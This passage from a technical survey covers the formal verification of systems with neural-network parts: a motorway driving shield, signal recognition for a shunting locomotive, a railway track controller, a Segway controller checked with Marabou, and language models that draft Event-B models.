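The team then used a verifier, NCubeV, to search for all inputs that satisfy the invariant but lead the network to choose an unsafe action. This search is possible because the inputs are a few positions and speeds rather than camera images. NCubeV took 3.6 hours to find all 14,917 regions of such inputs. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in usual traffic and 3,593 with emergency braking. None of the earlier 1,000 runs had started in one of these situations.

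For a second network, the team started 80% of the training runs in situations where braking could still prevent a crash, and made other cars begin an emergency stop with a probability of 15% per cycle. It also reduced each hidden layer to 16 neurons, because search time grows exponentially with network size. The better training improved the test result to no crashes in 1,000 runs with emergency braking, but the network was still unsafe. NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in usual traffic and 8,713 with emergency braking.

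### Differences between model and simulator

The agents supplied with the challenge did not match its written specification. According to the specification, SLOWER makes a moving car brake, but in the simulator it lowers a target speed, and a separate controller adjusts the car to that target. Prebet and colleagues give the example of a car at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, which accelerates even when SLOWER reduces the target to 15 m/s. They therefore trained new networks that set the acceleration directly.

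The simulator also controls the other cars with a model designed to study traffic congestion, in which drivers rarely brake hard. Agents trained there have little chance to learn about emergency stops. Vu's tests used the same simulator, so even the collision-free runs under the RSS shield provide little evidence about the emergency the formula was made for.

In some simulations of the second network, the car crashed even when it braked at once, which the proof rules out. There were 181 such cases in usual traffic and 40 with emergency braking. They occurred because the simulator calculates motion in small time steps. A car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² travels exactly 40 metres before it stops. If each step uses the speed at its start, the calculated distance is 41 metres with steps of a tenth of a second and 40.1 metres with steps of a hundredth. With finer steps these crashes disappeared,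 but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

The differences also affected the shield, which normally intervenes only while the traffic behaves as the proof assumes. In this simulator, the shield would have been off in most situations under that condition. The team reduced the condition to a check of the invariant and widened the permitted range of speeds because speeds in the simulator sometimes exceeded it. The absence of crashes with this shield is therefore partly an experimental result.

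Prebet and colleagues resolved the conflict over SLOWER in favour of their model because the written specification supported it. They acknowledge that the model could have been wrong instead, and that many projects have no written specification to settle such a conflict.

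## Trains that read signals with a neural network

Prebet and colleagues found a driving network's unsafe decisions with a search that is not feasible for camera images. But a driverless locomotive in a shunting yard, where railways assemble freight trains, needs a network that reads images if it is to obey the same trackside signals as human drivers.

From 2021 to 2024, the German research project KI-LOK studied how to test and certify such a locomotive. In its case study, a locomotive has to cross a small yard at least as safely as a human driver would. Computer scientists from the Düsseldorf group that develops ProB modelled the system in B. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) explain in *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* that they did not try to verify the image recogniser itself because nobody can define mathematically what it means to detect an obstacle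 correctly. They treated the recogniser as a black box and modelled the rest of the system.

### A proof that assumes perfect perception

The B model, published in 2023, has three parts. The environment part contains the signals, switches, obstacles and train movements. The perception part has separate operations for correct, false and missing detections. The control part uses the detections to decide how far the locomotive may move.

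The group wanted to show that the control part is safe whenever perception is correct. In words, the formula it checked with ProB reads:

```
G ( whenever the train moves forward, then one step earlier
       the controller had decided to move forward, and
       the train had correctly detected all signals, switches
       and obstacles and the course of the track )

⇒   G ( no dangerous situation )
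```

G means "always", so the first half of the formula requires correct perception before every forward movement in the run. If the train moves after misreading even one signal, the first half is false and the whole formula is true, even if the train then collides with something.

This condition is hard to meet over a whole journey. If a network is right in 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it gets through 100 steps without an error in only 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). The proof does not apply to the other 63%. Many of those runs may still end safely, because some errors, such as a false stop signal, only cause a delay.

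ProB could verify the formula only for reduced versions of the model, such as one in which the controller is given the signals' positions, because the full model had too many states. The group therefore used SimB to run simulations instead, at first with invented probabilities for each kind of perception error. The accuracy of the results depended on those guesses, so in 2024 the group replaced them with a real neural network.

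### Making the network show its evidence

The network was YOLOv8, a widely used object detector that draws a box around each object it finds and names its class. The group trained it further on shunting signs. Three of these signs look alike. Each shows two semicircles, which are level on Sh0, tilted 45 degrees on Sh1 and upright on Wn7. Sh0 means stop, while the other two allow the train to pass, so confusing Sh0 with either of them can cause an accident.

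To catch such mistakes, the group used certified control, an architecture that Daniel Jackson and colleagues at MIT proposed for cars in 2021. The network must output a certificate containing its claim and the evidence for it, and a small conventional program accepts or rejects the certificate. This checker does not have to find anything in the scene on its own, so it can be much simpler than the network and easier to verify.

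In Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, the certificate consists of the camera image, the box and the class of the sign. The checker then works as follows:

1. It cuts out the box, scales it to 206 by 206 pixels and converts it to grey.
2. It finds the contours in the picture and discards those that are too large or too small.
3. It fits a line through each remaining contour to measure its angle.
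4. It looks for two contours that do not overlap and have similar areas and angles.
5. It accepts the certificate if their angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one.

A pair of semicircles at 40 degrees can therefore pass as Sh1, which allows 27 to 63 degrees, but not as Sh0, which allows at most 18 degrees.

Roßbach and Leuschel tested the checker on 28,283 artificial images, made by pasting altered pictures of signs onto views from a driver's cab. For the small version of YOLOv8, the results were:

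| | Network alone | Network and checker |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 3,545 | 3 |
| Correct detections | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Share of the 43,638 signs detected | 61% | 52% |

The checker removed almost all the false detections and took about 0.7 milliseconds per certificate. However, it also rejected 3,959 correct detections, and it could not recover the 39% of signs that the network had missed.

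The published definition allows the angles of the two semicircles to differ by at most 20% of the angle itself. This permits a difference of 9 degrees at 45 degrees, but almost none near zero. Semicircles measured at 2 and 4 degrees fail, although the same difference is accepted at 44 and 46 degrees. The definition is therefore strictest for the stop sign, the most important sign, and a program that follows it literally will reject many good stop signs.

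The definition also compares a contour's area with the picture's height and width, which are lengths. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified the program against the definition, and anyone who tries will have to correct the definition first.

The method also depends on the simple shape of these signs. A person on the track has no fixed arrangement of contours, and Leuschel and colleagues saw little prospect of extending the checker to other signs and objects. In *Certified control for train sign classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) also call for more research before applying certified control to other tasks.

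### Five hundred runs per setting

Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, connected the real network and the real checker to the B model. In each simulation step, a program passes the network a random image that matches the train's position and the state of the signal. If the network detects a signal, the program triggers the matching operation in the model, for example the one for a false stop signal. If the network detects nothing, the model does not change. Afterwards, either the train moves forward and the controller updates its decision, or, in 25% of steps, something in the environment changes, such as the aspect of a signal.

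A safety shield in the B model provides a second form of protection. Unlike the motorway shields, which choose safe distances, this one uses a map of the signals. It ignores any detection where there is no signal. If the train approaches a known signal and the network does not detect it, the shield stops the train by disabling all movement.

Each run ended when a dangerous situation occurred or when the train could go no further. The group ran 500 simulations for each combination:

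| Protection | Safe runs | Distance travelled | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | – |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |
| Shield, and checker for permission signals only | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |

Without protection, the train was safe in all 500 runs because it hardly moved. In each run, the network soon reported a stop signal that did not exist, and the train halted, ending the run before the train reached a place where it could have detected a real signal. Gruteser and colleagues also measured distance because safety alone is as uninformative here as it is for the train in the first section that never leaves position 5.

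More than two thirds of the network's detections were false, but the shield's map let the train ignore those in places without a signal. The train then travelled almost 40 times as far, and 86 of the 500 runs became dangerous.

With the checker alone, no false detection reached the controller, but 184 runs still became dangerous. Some real stop signals did not reach the controller because the network missed them or the checker rejected them. These runs need not contradict the 2023 proof, which covers only trains that detect every signal correctly.

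### A signal that returns to stop

Gruteser and colleagues expected the two protections to work better together. They replayed the dangerous runs in ProB to find out why the combination did worse than the shield alone, and found runs of this kind:

| Step | Actual signal | Network | Checker | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sh1, proceed | Sh1 | accepts | may pass the signal |
| 2 | changes to Sh0, stop | – | – | may pass the signal |
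| 3 | Sh0, stop | Sh0 | rejects | may pass the signal |
| 4 | Sh0, stop | – | – | passes the signal |

The network is right every time in this example. But in step 3 the checker fails to recognise the stop sign and discards the correct detection, so the controller still relies on the permission from step 1. The shield does not intervene because it only guards against a known signal that the train has never detected, and the train has already detected this one.

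The checker had unexpected trouble with stop signals in these simulations. Gruteser and colleagues do not give the cause, but the narrow tolerance for level semicircles may have contributed.

The last row of the table supports their explanation. When the checker examined only permission signals and let every stop signal through, the share of safe runs rose from 63.0% to 80.4%. The shield alone gave 82.8%, and 500 runs are too few to distinguish these two results. Most of the harm therefore came from applying the same test to stop signals as to permissions, because a train that only waits when a permission is rejected can drive on when a stop signal is rejected.

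The exemption also depends on the map. When a checker let stop signals through without the shield, the train barely moved, reaching 6.1 distance units, because nothing filtered out false stop signals.

About one run in five still became dangerous with both the shield and the exemption. The same sequence can occur if the network itself misses the sign in step 3. One remedy would be to let a permission expire unless the train keeps confirming it, but with a weak network the train would stop at nearly every signal. If the network and checker confirm a sign in 52% of pictures, as on the artificial images, and each picture is independent, the chance of ten confirmations in a row is about one in 700. A rule that tolerates two failures and stops the train at the third would be more practical, but if a signal changed to stop, the train could continue for up to two more steps. The group did not test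 either rule.

### From a conditional proof to an accident rate

The percentages do not predict how often a real locomotive would have an accident. The group trained the network partly so that it would make mistakes for the experiments, not to get the best possible results. It also arbitrarily set the distance at which signals become visible to 10 units. The network does not estimate distances, so the model places every detected signal at the same distance ahead of the train, even if the real signal is closer. A signal in a real yard is also unlikely to change as often as the simulation allows.

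The images came from videos of the track, and the program picked a new one at random in each step. A real approach to a signal produces a series of similar images, so if the network misses a dirty sign once, it may miss it throughout the approach. Gruteser and colleagues tried a commercial train simulator, which would have shown continuous journeys, but found it hard to synchronize with the B model and have not yet simulated real train rides.

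Even so, the experiment shows how tests can complement a proof that assumes correct perception. Leuschel and colleagues propose building a safety case from systematic test images, a model of the whole system and a runtime checker. The resulting error rate holds only if the test images are representative of the real yard.

According to ter Beek and colleagues, the two highest safety levels for railway systems allow between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. To show with 95% confidence that a locomotive meets even the less strict rate, 10⁻⁷, by test runs alone, engineers would have to drive it for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a dangerous failure.

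Using several independent recognisers could reduce testing. If each of two networks misses a signal in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss it in one case in 10,000. Leuschel and colleagues mention a project that used this argument to bring the calculated error rate below the permitted limit. But fog affects every camera at once, so someone also has to show that the errors are independent.

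### A verified controller for a proposed track

Certified control avoids these rates where a conventional program can check the network's answer completely. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) explores this approach for determining how much free track lies ahead. A neural network proposes a path for the track in the camera image. A controller, developed with the B method and running on a safety-grade computer, then checks whether the path satisfies physical and geometric constraints.

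Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes what appears to be the same prototype, which CLEARSY built in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC). Its network is a U-Net, a type that marks regions of an image, trained on only 650 pictures from a train simulation game. It was right about 90% of the time. The controller receives the path together with an image from a second camera, and checks it in three steps:

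1. It looks for the edges of two rails in the second image, but only along the proposed path.
2. It verifies that the lines could be rails 1,435 millimetres apart, with permitted curves and slopes.
3. It calculates the distance to the end of the path.

If a check fails, the output is zero and the train has no free track to use. The controller's program stays simple because it never has to search the image for rails, which is the difficult part of the task.

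The geometry follows from the way a camera projects objects. Rails that are further away appear closer together:

```
spacing in the image  =  focal length × 1.435 m / distance
```

A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows the rails 28.7 pixels apart at 50 metres and 7.2 pixels apart at 200 metres. At 200 metres, an error of up to one pixel can put the calculated distance anywhere between 176 and 232 metres. The controller must never report more free track than there is, so it would have to use the shortest distance that fits the measurement. Henon acknowledges that the prototype measures distance poorly because its cameras have no zoom.

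### Real tracks that are not safe to use

Henon divides the safety argument into four claims:

- A path that passes the checks really is free track.
- The geometric formulas are correct.
- The program implements these formulas correctly.
- The computer executes the program correctly.

Proof in B can establish that the program implements the formulas, as it did for the line 14 metro software. The safety computer protects against hardware faults. Neither establishes that a path that passes the checks is free. To show that, Henon relies on the claim that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart in front of the train.

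A wrong path usually fails these checks. If the network draws the track straight through a parked wagon, the second camera shows no rails there. If the path follows the edge of a platform, the spacing is wrong. But two kinds of mistake could pass the checks as Henon describes them.

The first is a path along the wrong track. Suppose a switch directs the train to the left, where wagons are standing, and the network proposes the empty track straight ahead. That track has visible rails, the right spacing and a permitted curve, so the controller reports it as free. Henon notes that multiple tracks need further attention. A controller that also received the switch positions could reject this path.

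An obstacle that leaves the rails visible is harder to rule out. A person lying between the rails, or a beam hanging over them, may not hide either rail from the camera. The controller checks for rails but not whether the space between and above them is empty. A proof of the program would not reveal this problem, because the program would still meet its specification.

According to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), safety in this design depends only on the controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works internally. That is right about the network, but the controller's safety depends on the claim about parallel lines. This is still an improvement, because engineers can discuss that claim, look for exceptions and add checks against them, which they cannot do with millions of trained weights.

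The design also avoids the problem with stop signals in KI-LOK. The network can only propose that the train may go, so every rejection makes the train's behaviour more cautious. A poor network would cause many unnecessary stops, but the controller would still reject any path that fails the checks.

Lecomte presents the work as ongoing and does not address the full certification process. The controller needs more work before industry can use it, and Henon expects a real system to combine several types of sensor instead of relying on cameras. CLEARSY announced in *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) that UIC would soon publish a recommendation based on the study. For the ECOTRAIN, a new light rail shuttle, CLEARSY (2026) has designed a more conventional system, which detects obstacles by comparing a radar scan of the track with a reference scan.

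### Attempts at certification in 2026

Railway standards offer little guidance for a network that reads signals. In February 2025, the driverless regional train project safe.trAIn (2025) listed the lack of any safety standard for AI-based perception in railways among its main obstacles. Ter Beek and colleagues expect language models to stay outside safety-critical railway components and help engineers without needing certification themselves. A network that reads signals cannot be kept outside those components, because its output decides whether the train moves.

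In *Yard to station automatic movement model report*, Jousselin and Bourhis (2026) tested signal recognition for the French railway company SNCF in a simulated journey from a depot to a station. They used three networks based on YOLOv11, a later version of the detector in KI-LOK. One finds the rails, another the signals, and the third the lit lamps. If an image contains several signals, the program selects the one closest to the rails.

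They estimated the chance of reading a single real image correctly, assuming at most two signals per image and at most two lit lamps on each signal. The program looks for lamps only on the selected signal, so the formula counts two lamps:

```
rails      signals     lamps
0.99   ×   0.96²   ×   0.97²    ≈   0.86
```

The target was 0.90. The program combines the results from 70 consecutive images to filter out occasional errors. In good visibility, it read the signals correctly in all three test scenarios. At night and in bad weather, its output was unstable, mainly because it failed to detect the signals. Combining images does not help much in these conditions, since the same fog affects all 70. Jousselin and Bourhis warn that errors are often correlated, and they recorded the requirement for bad conditions as failed.

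Combining images also takes time. The 70 images correspond to about three seconds of video at 25 images per second, but the program processed only 6.5 images per second. On a real train, it would need almost 11 seconds to process 70 images, and a train at 30 km/h travels 90 metres in that time. Even at the target rate of 10 images per second, it would need seven seconds. Jousselin and Bourhis expect a graphics processor to make the program about ten times faster.

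The same project used a verification tool to show that two trains never occupy the same section of a small line with three signals. The tool first returned a counterexample in which both trains start in the same section. Jousselin and Bourhis added the assumption that the trains start in different sections, and the tool then found no violation. This model contains no camera or neural network, and its trains read every signal correctly.

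## A Segway balanced by a neural network

Nobody could write a mathematical specification for the networks that read railway signals, but a network that balances a two-wheeled robot is easier to specify because a short formula can already balance the robot. *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) uses this formula as the specification and shows how to prove that a trained network's outputs stay close to the formula's. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds tool support and a numerical result.

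Their example is RoboStar's model of a small Segway, which falls over unless its motors keep correcting it. When it tips forwards, the wheels have to drive forwards to get back underneath it. The original software calculates the correction in every control cycle:

```
output  =  P × error  +  D × difference
```

The error is the gap between the measured tilt and the desired one, and the difference is the change in the error since the last reading. P and D are constants. The P term pushes harder the further the robot leans, and the D term damps its swinging. For example, with P = 0.6 and D = 0.3, an error of 0.4 and a difference of 0.2 give 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.30.

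In the RoboChart model, the network replaces the controller that contains this formula and has the same two inputs and the same output. The formula was originally part of a larger controller, and the team used refinement to justify moving it into a separate controller.

### Nodes as processes

A neural network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs this total, or zero if the total is negative. This last step, max(0, x), is called ReLU.

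In the CSP model, every node is a process. The notation c?x means receiving a value x on channel c, and c!v means sending the value v. Simplified, a node with two inputs consists of three small processes:

```
EDGE1    =  input1?x → weighted1!(weight1 × x) → SKIP
EDGE2    =  input2?x → weighted2!(weight2 × x) → SKIP
COLLECT  =  weighted1?a → weighted2?b → result!max(0, a + b + bias) → SKIP
```

The three run together, and the model hides the weighted values from outside view. Attala and colleagues give the example of a node whose inputs are both 1, with weights of 0.5 and a bias of 0.75:

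```
max(0,  0.5 × 1  +  0.5 × 1  +  0.75)   =   1.75
```

If the bias were −1.5, the sum would be −0.5 and the node would output 0.

The nodes of a layer run in parallel, and each sends its result to every node in the next layer. An observer sees only the inputs and outputs of the whole network. The Segway's network has one hidden node and one output node, so training had to find only three weights and two biases.

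Real programs often calculate many nodes at once, so the 2023 model lets the nodes finish in any order. The proof uses a simpler model with a fixed order. In the doctoral thesis *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (2023), Attala used FDR to check that the two models give the same results for various input and layer sizes. For other sizes, Attala relied on a general argument that the network is deterministic.

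### Refinement with a tolerance

Suppose the trained network outputs 0.31 instead of 0.30 for the inputs 0.4 and 0.2. The specification has the trace ⟨error.0.4, difference.0.2, output.0.30⟩ but not the same trace with 0.31, so the refinement fails. Training reduces a network's errors but rarely removes them, so almost any trained network would fail this check. FDR confirmed refinement in both directions for a version of the Segway's network with only a few possible values, but such a coarse model does not show how large the real network's errors are.

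The team therefore loosens the specification first and then requires ordinary refinement:

```
SPEC    =  error?e → difference?d → output!(P × e + D × d) → SPEC

LOOSE   =  error?e → difference?d
              → output!(any value within ε of P × e + D × d) → LOOSE

NETWORK conforms to SPEC with tolerance ε     means     LOOSE ⊑ NETWORK
```

In the example, with ε = 0.085, the network may output any value from 0.215 to 0.385. The tolerance applies only to output values, so the network must still accept both inputs, produce one output and start again. A network that stops responding does not conform, because this kind of refinement covers refusals and divergences as well as traces.

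The following theorem lets conformance build on earlier refinement steps. A is an abstract model, B a more detailed one, and N the network:

```
A ⊑ B   and   N conforms to B with tolerance ε
                          ⇒   N conforms to A with tolerance ε
```

This is because A allows everything B does, so the loosened A allows everything the loosened B does, including all of N's behaviour. A team can therefore refine a design in the usual way until it contains a formula, then replace the formula with a network in the last step.

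Attala notes that conformance, unlike refinement, is not transitive, so errors can add up over successive replacements. If one network stays within 0.085 of the formula and a second stays within 0.085 of the first, the second may be as much as 0.17 away from the formula.

### Isabelle for the events, Marabou for the numbers

FDR cannot handle real numbers, so the team moved the proof to the theorem prover Isabelle. RoboTool translates the network into Circus, a language that adds variables and data to CSP. The meaning of a Circus process is a reactive contract, which has three parts:

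- The precondition states when the process cannot diverge.
- The pericondition states what the process may have done so far, and what it may refuse, while it waits for its environment.
- The postcondition states what it has done by the time it finishes.

In the contract for one cycle of the balance controller, the precondition is always true. The pericondition forbids the controller from refusing the error at the start, the difference after that, or the correct output after both. The postcondition requires the finished trace to consist of these three events. One contract refines another if its precondition is the same or weaker and its pericondition and postcondition are the same or stronger.

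All networks of this type have contracts of the same form. So do all conventional controllers that read their inputs, write their outputs and start afresh. Attala and colleagues compared the two forms in general and proved that conformance follows from a purely numerical condition. For the Segway, it is:

```
for all permitted inputs e and d:     | network(e, d) − (P × e + D × d) |  ≤  ε
```

This condition contains no events, so a specialised tool can check it. The team chose Marabou, which had proved a set of properties twice as fast as 13 other tools in an earlier comparison. Daggitt (2026) describes such tools as specialised SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of constraints. Here, the constraints describe a violation of the condition, so the condition holds if Marabou proves that no inputs satisfy them. If Marabou does find such inputs, developers can use this counterexample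 to retrain the network.

ReLU makes this search easier because each node either outputs zero or passes on its sum unchanged. Both cases are linear, so the solver can use linear arithmetic for each combination of cases, but a network with n such nodes can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

The tools were not fully connected in 2025. The automatic translation from Circus to contracts in Isabelle was still being developed. Marabou can produce a certificate for its result, but Isabelle did not yet check it, so the proof relied on Marabou being correct.

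### One hundred intervals

Attala and colleagues report a tolerance of ε = 0.085 for values normalised to the range 0 to 1, which they divide into 100 intervals. They use intervals because Marabou cannot check a condition of this form directly for all real inputs. Within each interval, they compare the network's output with the lowest and highest values of the formula. These are easy to find if P and D are positive, because the formula then increases with both inputs.

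With P = 0.6 and D = 0.3 again, take the box in which the error is between 0.40 and 0.41 and the difference between 0.20 and 0.21:

```
lowest value of the formula      0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20  =  0.300
highest value of the formula     0.6 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.21  =  0.309

violation if    network  ≥  0.300 + 0.085  =  0.385
         or     network  ≤  0.309 − 0.085  =  0.224
```

If Marabou finds no violation, the network's output in this box lies between 0.224 and 0.385. The correct output lies between 0.300 and 0.309, so the two differ by less than 0.085. The actual queries allow an extra millionth because Marabou does not support strict inequalities.

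The 2023 paper mistakenly swaps the two values. Under its condition, a high output would count as a violation only if it reached 0.309 + 0.085 = 0.394. An output of 0.39 would pass even where the correct value is 0.30, an error of 0.09. The 2025 paper corrects this.

The intervals also have to be narrow. With only ten intervals per input, the formula changes by 0.09 within a box, so even a perfect network would fail the check with ε = 0.085.

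It is unclear how many boxes the team checked, because neither paper states the total number of queries. The 2023 paper numbers the intervals of the two inputs separately and requires a check for every combination, which makes 10,000 boxes for 100 intervals per input. The 2025 paper gives both inputs the same interval number and describes one query per interval. Read literally, this description gives 100 queries, each pairing the error and difference intervals that share a number. These boxes form the diagonal of the grid and cover 1% of it.

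Checking only the diagonal would miss serious errors. A network that ignores the difference and outputs 0.9 × error would pass all 100 queries, because the weights 0.6 and 0.3 add up to 0.9 and the two inputs are almost equal in every box. But for an error of 0.9 and a difference of 0.1, it outputs 0.81 instead of 0.57, off by almost three times the tolerance. The shared number may be a notation slip, but the bound of 0.085 holds for all inputs only if the team checked the full grid.

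A full grid is manageable for two inputs, but n inputs require 100ⁿ boxes. Three inputs require a million boxes, and five require ten billion. At a thousand queries per second, checking the grid for five inputs would take almost four months.

The Segway's network is small enough that an engineer could do without the grid. Its output, plotted over the two inputs, consists of at most three flat pieces separated by parallel lines. The error relative to a linear formula is largest at a corner of one of these pieces, so calculating the error at every corner, of which there are at most eight, would give the exact maximum. The interval method would be more useful for larger networks, but both papers apply it only to this one.

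### From a tolerance to a balanced robot

A tolerance of 0.085 may be too large for a robot that is nearly upright. If the normalised range from 0 to 1 stands for motor commands from −100 (full speed backwards) to 100 (full speed forwards), the tolerance is 17. When the formula gives 10 forwards, the network may output 7 backwards and still conform.

Whether the robot stays upright also depends on its physics. In a simplified model, gravity accelerates the tilt in proportion to the tilt itself, and the controller works against it with a strength K:

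```
acceleration of tilt   =   10 × tilt  −  K × tilt  −  damping  +  network error
```

If the network error stays at 0.5, the robot comes to rest at a tilt of 0.5 / (K − 10), where the right-hand side is zero. With K = 20, it leans by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. With the same error and K = 11, it would have to lean by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, and a real Segway would probably fall over.

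In 2023, Attala and colleagues wrote that they choose ε according to the needs of the system. For a Segway, this requires a calculation like the one above but with realistic physics, and neither paper contains one. The 2025 paper says that other researchers verify quantitative properties by modelling software and physics together, and that such properties are not its focus. Neither paper reports a run in which the network balances the robot, although RoboStar had already built a simulation of the original Segway.

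The team proved one property of the complete control software, which applies when P is the only nonzero constant and the measured angle is within its limits. In the original model, the software then sets the speed of both motors to the angle multiplied by P. Attala and colleagues report that the version with the network has the same property up to a tolerance. This confirms that the correction reaches the motors, but only for a Segway with D = 0, which has nothing to damp its swinging.

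The rest of the software can also change the effect of a tolerance. If another component triples the network's output, an error of 0.085 becomes 0.255. If it compares the output with a threshold, even a small error can trigger a different event, and the robot may do something the original never does. Attala acknowledges that conformance, unlike refinement in CSP, does not in general carry over from a component to the whole system.

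### Memory, perception and a formula that already works

The method covers only controllers that store nothing from one cycle to the next. The balance formula qualifies because it receives the difference as an input, so another part of the software must store the previous error. Many controllers also add up past errors to correct a lasting lean. This sum could be a third input, but the grid would then grow from 10,000 boxes to a million. Attala and colleagues expect recurrent networks, which have internal memory, to require larger changes to the method, and fewer tools can verify them.

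The method also does not cover perception. Attala calls specifying recognition networks an open problem and considers the reliability of existing specifications debatable. For these networks, Attala proposes ruling out certain behaviours and situations instead of proving a limit on the error.

There is little reason to replace the Segway's formula, which already works, with a neural network. If P and D are positive, a single node with P and D as its weights and a bias of 0 computes the formula exactly for inputs between 0 and 1. An engineer could enter these weights by hand, without training the network or allowing a tolerance.

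Replacing an existing solution with a neural network makes more sense when the existing one needs a lot of storage or computation. Attala gives the example of an aircraft collision avoidance system that used a large lookup table. A neural network reduced the storage by a factor of 1,000 and ran faster. The table could serve as a specification for the network, although dividing each of the five inputs into 100 intervals would make the grid impractically large.

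Under the conformance theorem, a specification can also permit several outputs for the same inputs. For example, it could require a correction in the right direction without fixing the exact amount. However, the interval method for Marabou needs a monotonic function that gives one correct output for each set of inputs.

Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock (2024) argue in *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* that networks can learn complex relationships and adapt to new conditions, but warn that they need a lot of training data and that the resulting controller may be unstable. The proof, however, applies only to fixed weights, so if the robot kept learning in use, someone would have to run Marabou again after every change.

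### How large a network verifiers can handle

The size of network a verifier can handle depends on the property. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, distinguish three kinds:

- Geometric properties concern the area around known inputs. Local robustness, for example, requires that a small change to a given picture have little effect on the output.
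- Hyper-properties, such as global robustness, require a guarantee for any input.
- Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean.

The standard example of a domain-specific property comes from the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which have five inputs and 300 hidden nodes. If another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". A verifier can check this property without dividing the inputs into a fine grid because the requirement is the same throughout the region the property covers, whereas the Segway's correct output changes with every input.

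*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 benchmarks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits within a benchmark can total at most six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, because wrongly declaring a network safe is worse than giving up.

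The benchmarks include ACAS Xu and VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But a typical verification task for an image classifier checks only local robustness around one picture. Searching a large range of inputs is much harder, and took 3.6 hours even for the much smaller highway-driving network. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

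Some of the competing tools address whether a Segway stays upright. CORA can analyse a network together with the system it controls, for example to show that a car keeps a safe distance for a certain time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, can help verify Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that keeps decreasing until the system comes to rest, much like a variant in Event-B. For a Segway, such a function could show that the robot returns upright from any tilt within a certain range.

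Even then, the proof may not apply exactly to the program on the robot. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers often calculate with real numbers, while the running network uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded. The competition tool PyRAT accounts for this rounding.

Cordeiro and colleagues also say that support for connecting proofs about a network to proofs about the surrounding system is still at an early stage. The conformance theorem connects the two for one kind of controller. In July 2026, the York group presented further work on automating proofs about robot software in Isabelle, according to RoboStar (2026). This work uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each component relies on stated assumptions about the others. A bound on a network's error could be one of these assumptions.

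## Language models that write Event-B models

In the cases so far, the learned component is part of the product, so its mistakes can cause an accident while the system runs. A language model that drafts an Event-B model is used before the product exists, and Rodin can check the proofs. The language model's mistakes are dangerous only if they remain in the finished Event-B model.

The main reason to use language models to write Event-B models is to lower cost. According to CLEARSY's *An overview of formal methods for safer systems* (2026), industry still uses formal methods only for systems that cannot tolerate any faults. On the Canarsie metro line, manual proof was only about a fifth of the modelling and proof work, which limits what a better prover could save. A program that drafts models from written requirements might reduce the rest.

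### From a list of requirements to a chain of machines

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Event-B Agent*, describe a program that does this inside Rodin:

1. A language model assigns each requirement to a refinement step and describes the gluing invariants between the steps in English.
2. For each step, it writes a machine in a fixed format that excludes most syntax errors. Rodin compiles the machine and returns the remaining errors for correction.
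3. ProB searches a small version of the machine for violated invariants, and Rodin's provers attempt the proof obligations.
4. If an obligation remains unproved, the program compares the state of the proof with seven known patterns and recommends repairs. The language model chooses an operation from a fixed list, such as strengthening a guard, and supplies the formula.

The program accepts a series of repairs only if Rodin can then prove the obligation. Rodin replays the earlier proofs after every change to the model.

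One example is a search for the smallest value in a list f. The abstract machine contains only the answer, a position j. The detailed machine adds a scanning position i, which starts at 1, and its gluing invariant requires f(j) to be the smallest of the first i values.

Another invariant requires j to be 0 while i is 1. The event *find_not_better* increases i by 1 and leaves j unchanged, and Rodin could not prove that it preserves this invariant. If i were 0 and j were 5, the event would break the invariant by producing i = 1 and j = 5. The search never reaches a state like i = 0 and j = 5, but no hypothesis excluded it. Event-B Agent added the guard i ≥ 1 to the event, and the proof succeeded.

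This guard is harmless because i is never less than 1. An expert might have made i ≥ 1 an invariant instead, which Rodin would have had to prove for every event. A new guard requires no such proof because it only restricts when the event may occur.

### Results on 27 systems

The benchmark contains 27 systems with 3 to 24 requirements each, including classic examples collected by Abrial. All methods used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The comparison methods were GPT-5 with Rodin's automatic provers, the coding tool Cursor, and *PAT-Agent* (2025), which corrects its models with a model checker but does not use proofs.

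| Method | Obligations proved | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled | Refinement obligations proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and provers | 89.2% | 92.5% | 69.0% | – |
| Cursor | 90.1% | 89.3% | 68.9% | – |
| PAT-Agent | 95.6% | 92.1% | 75.8% | – |
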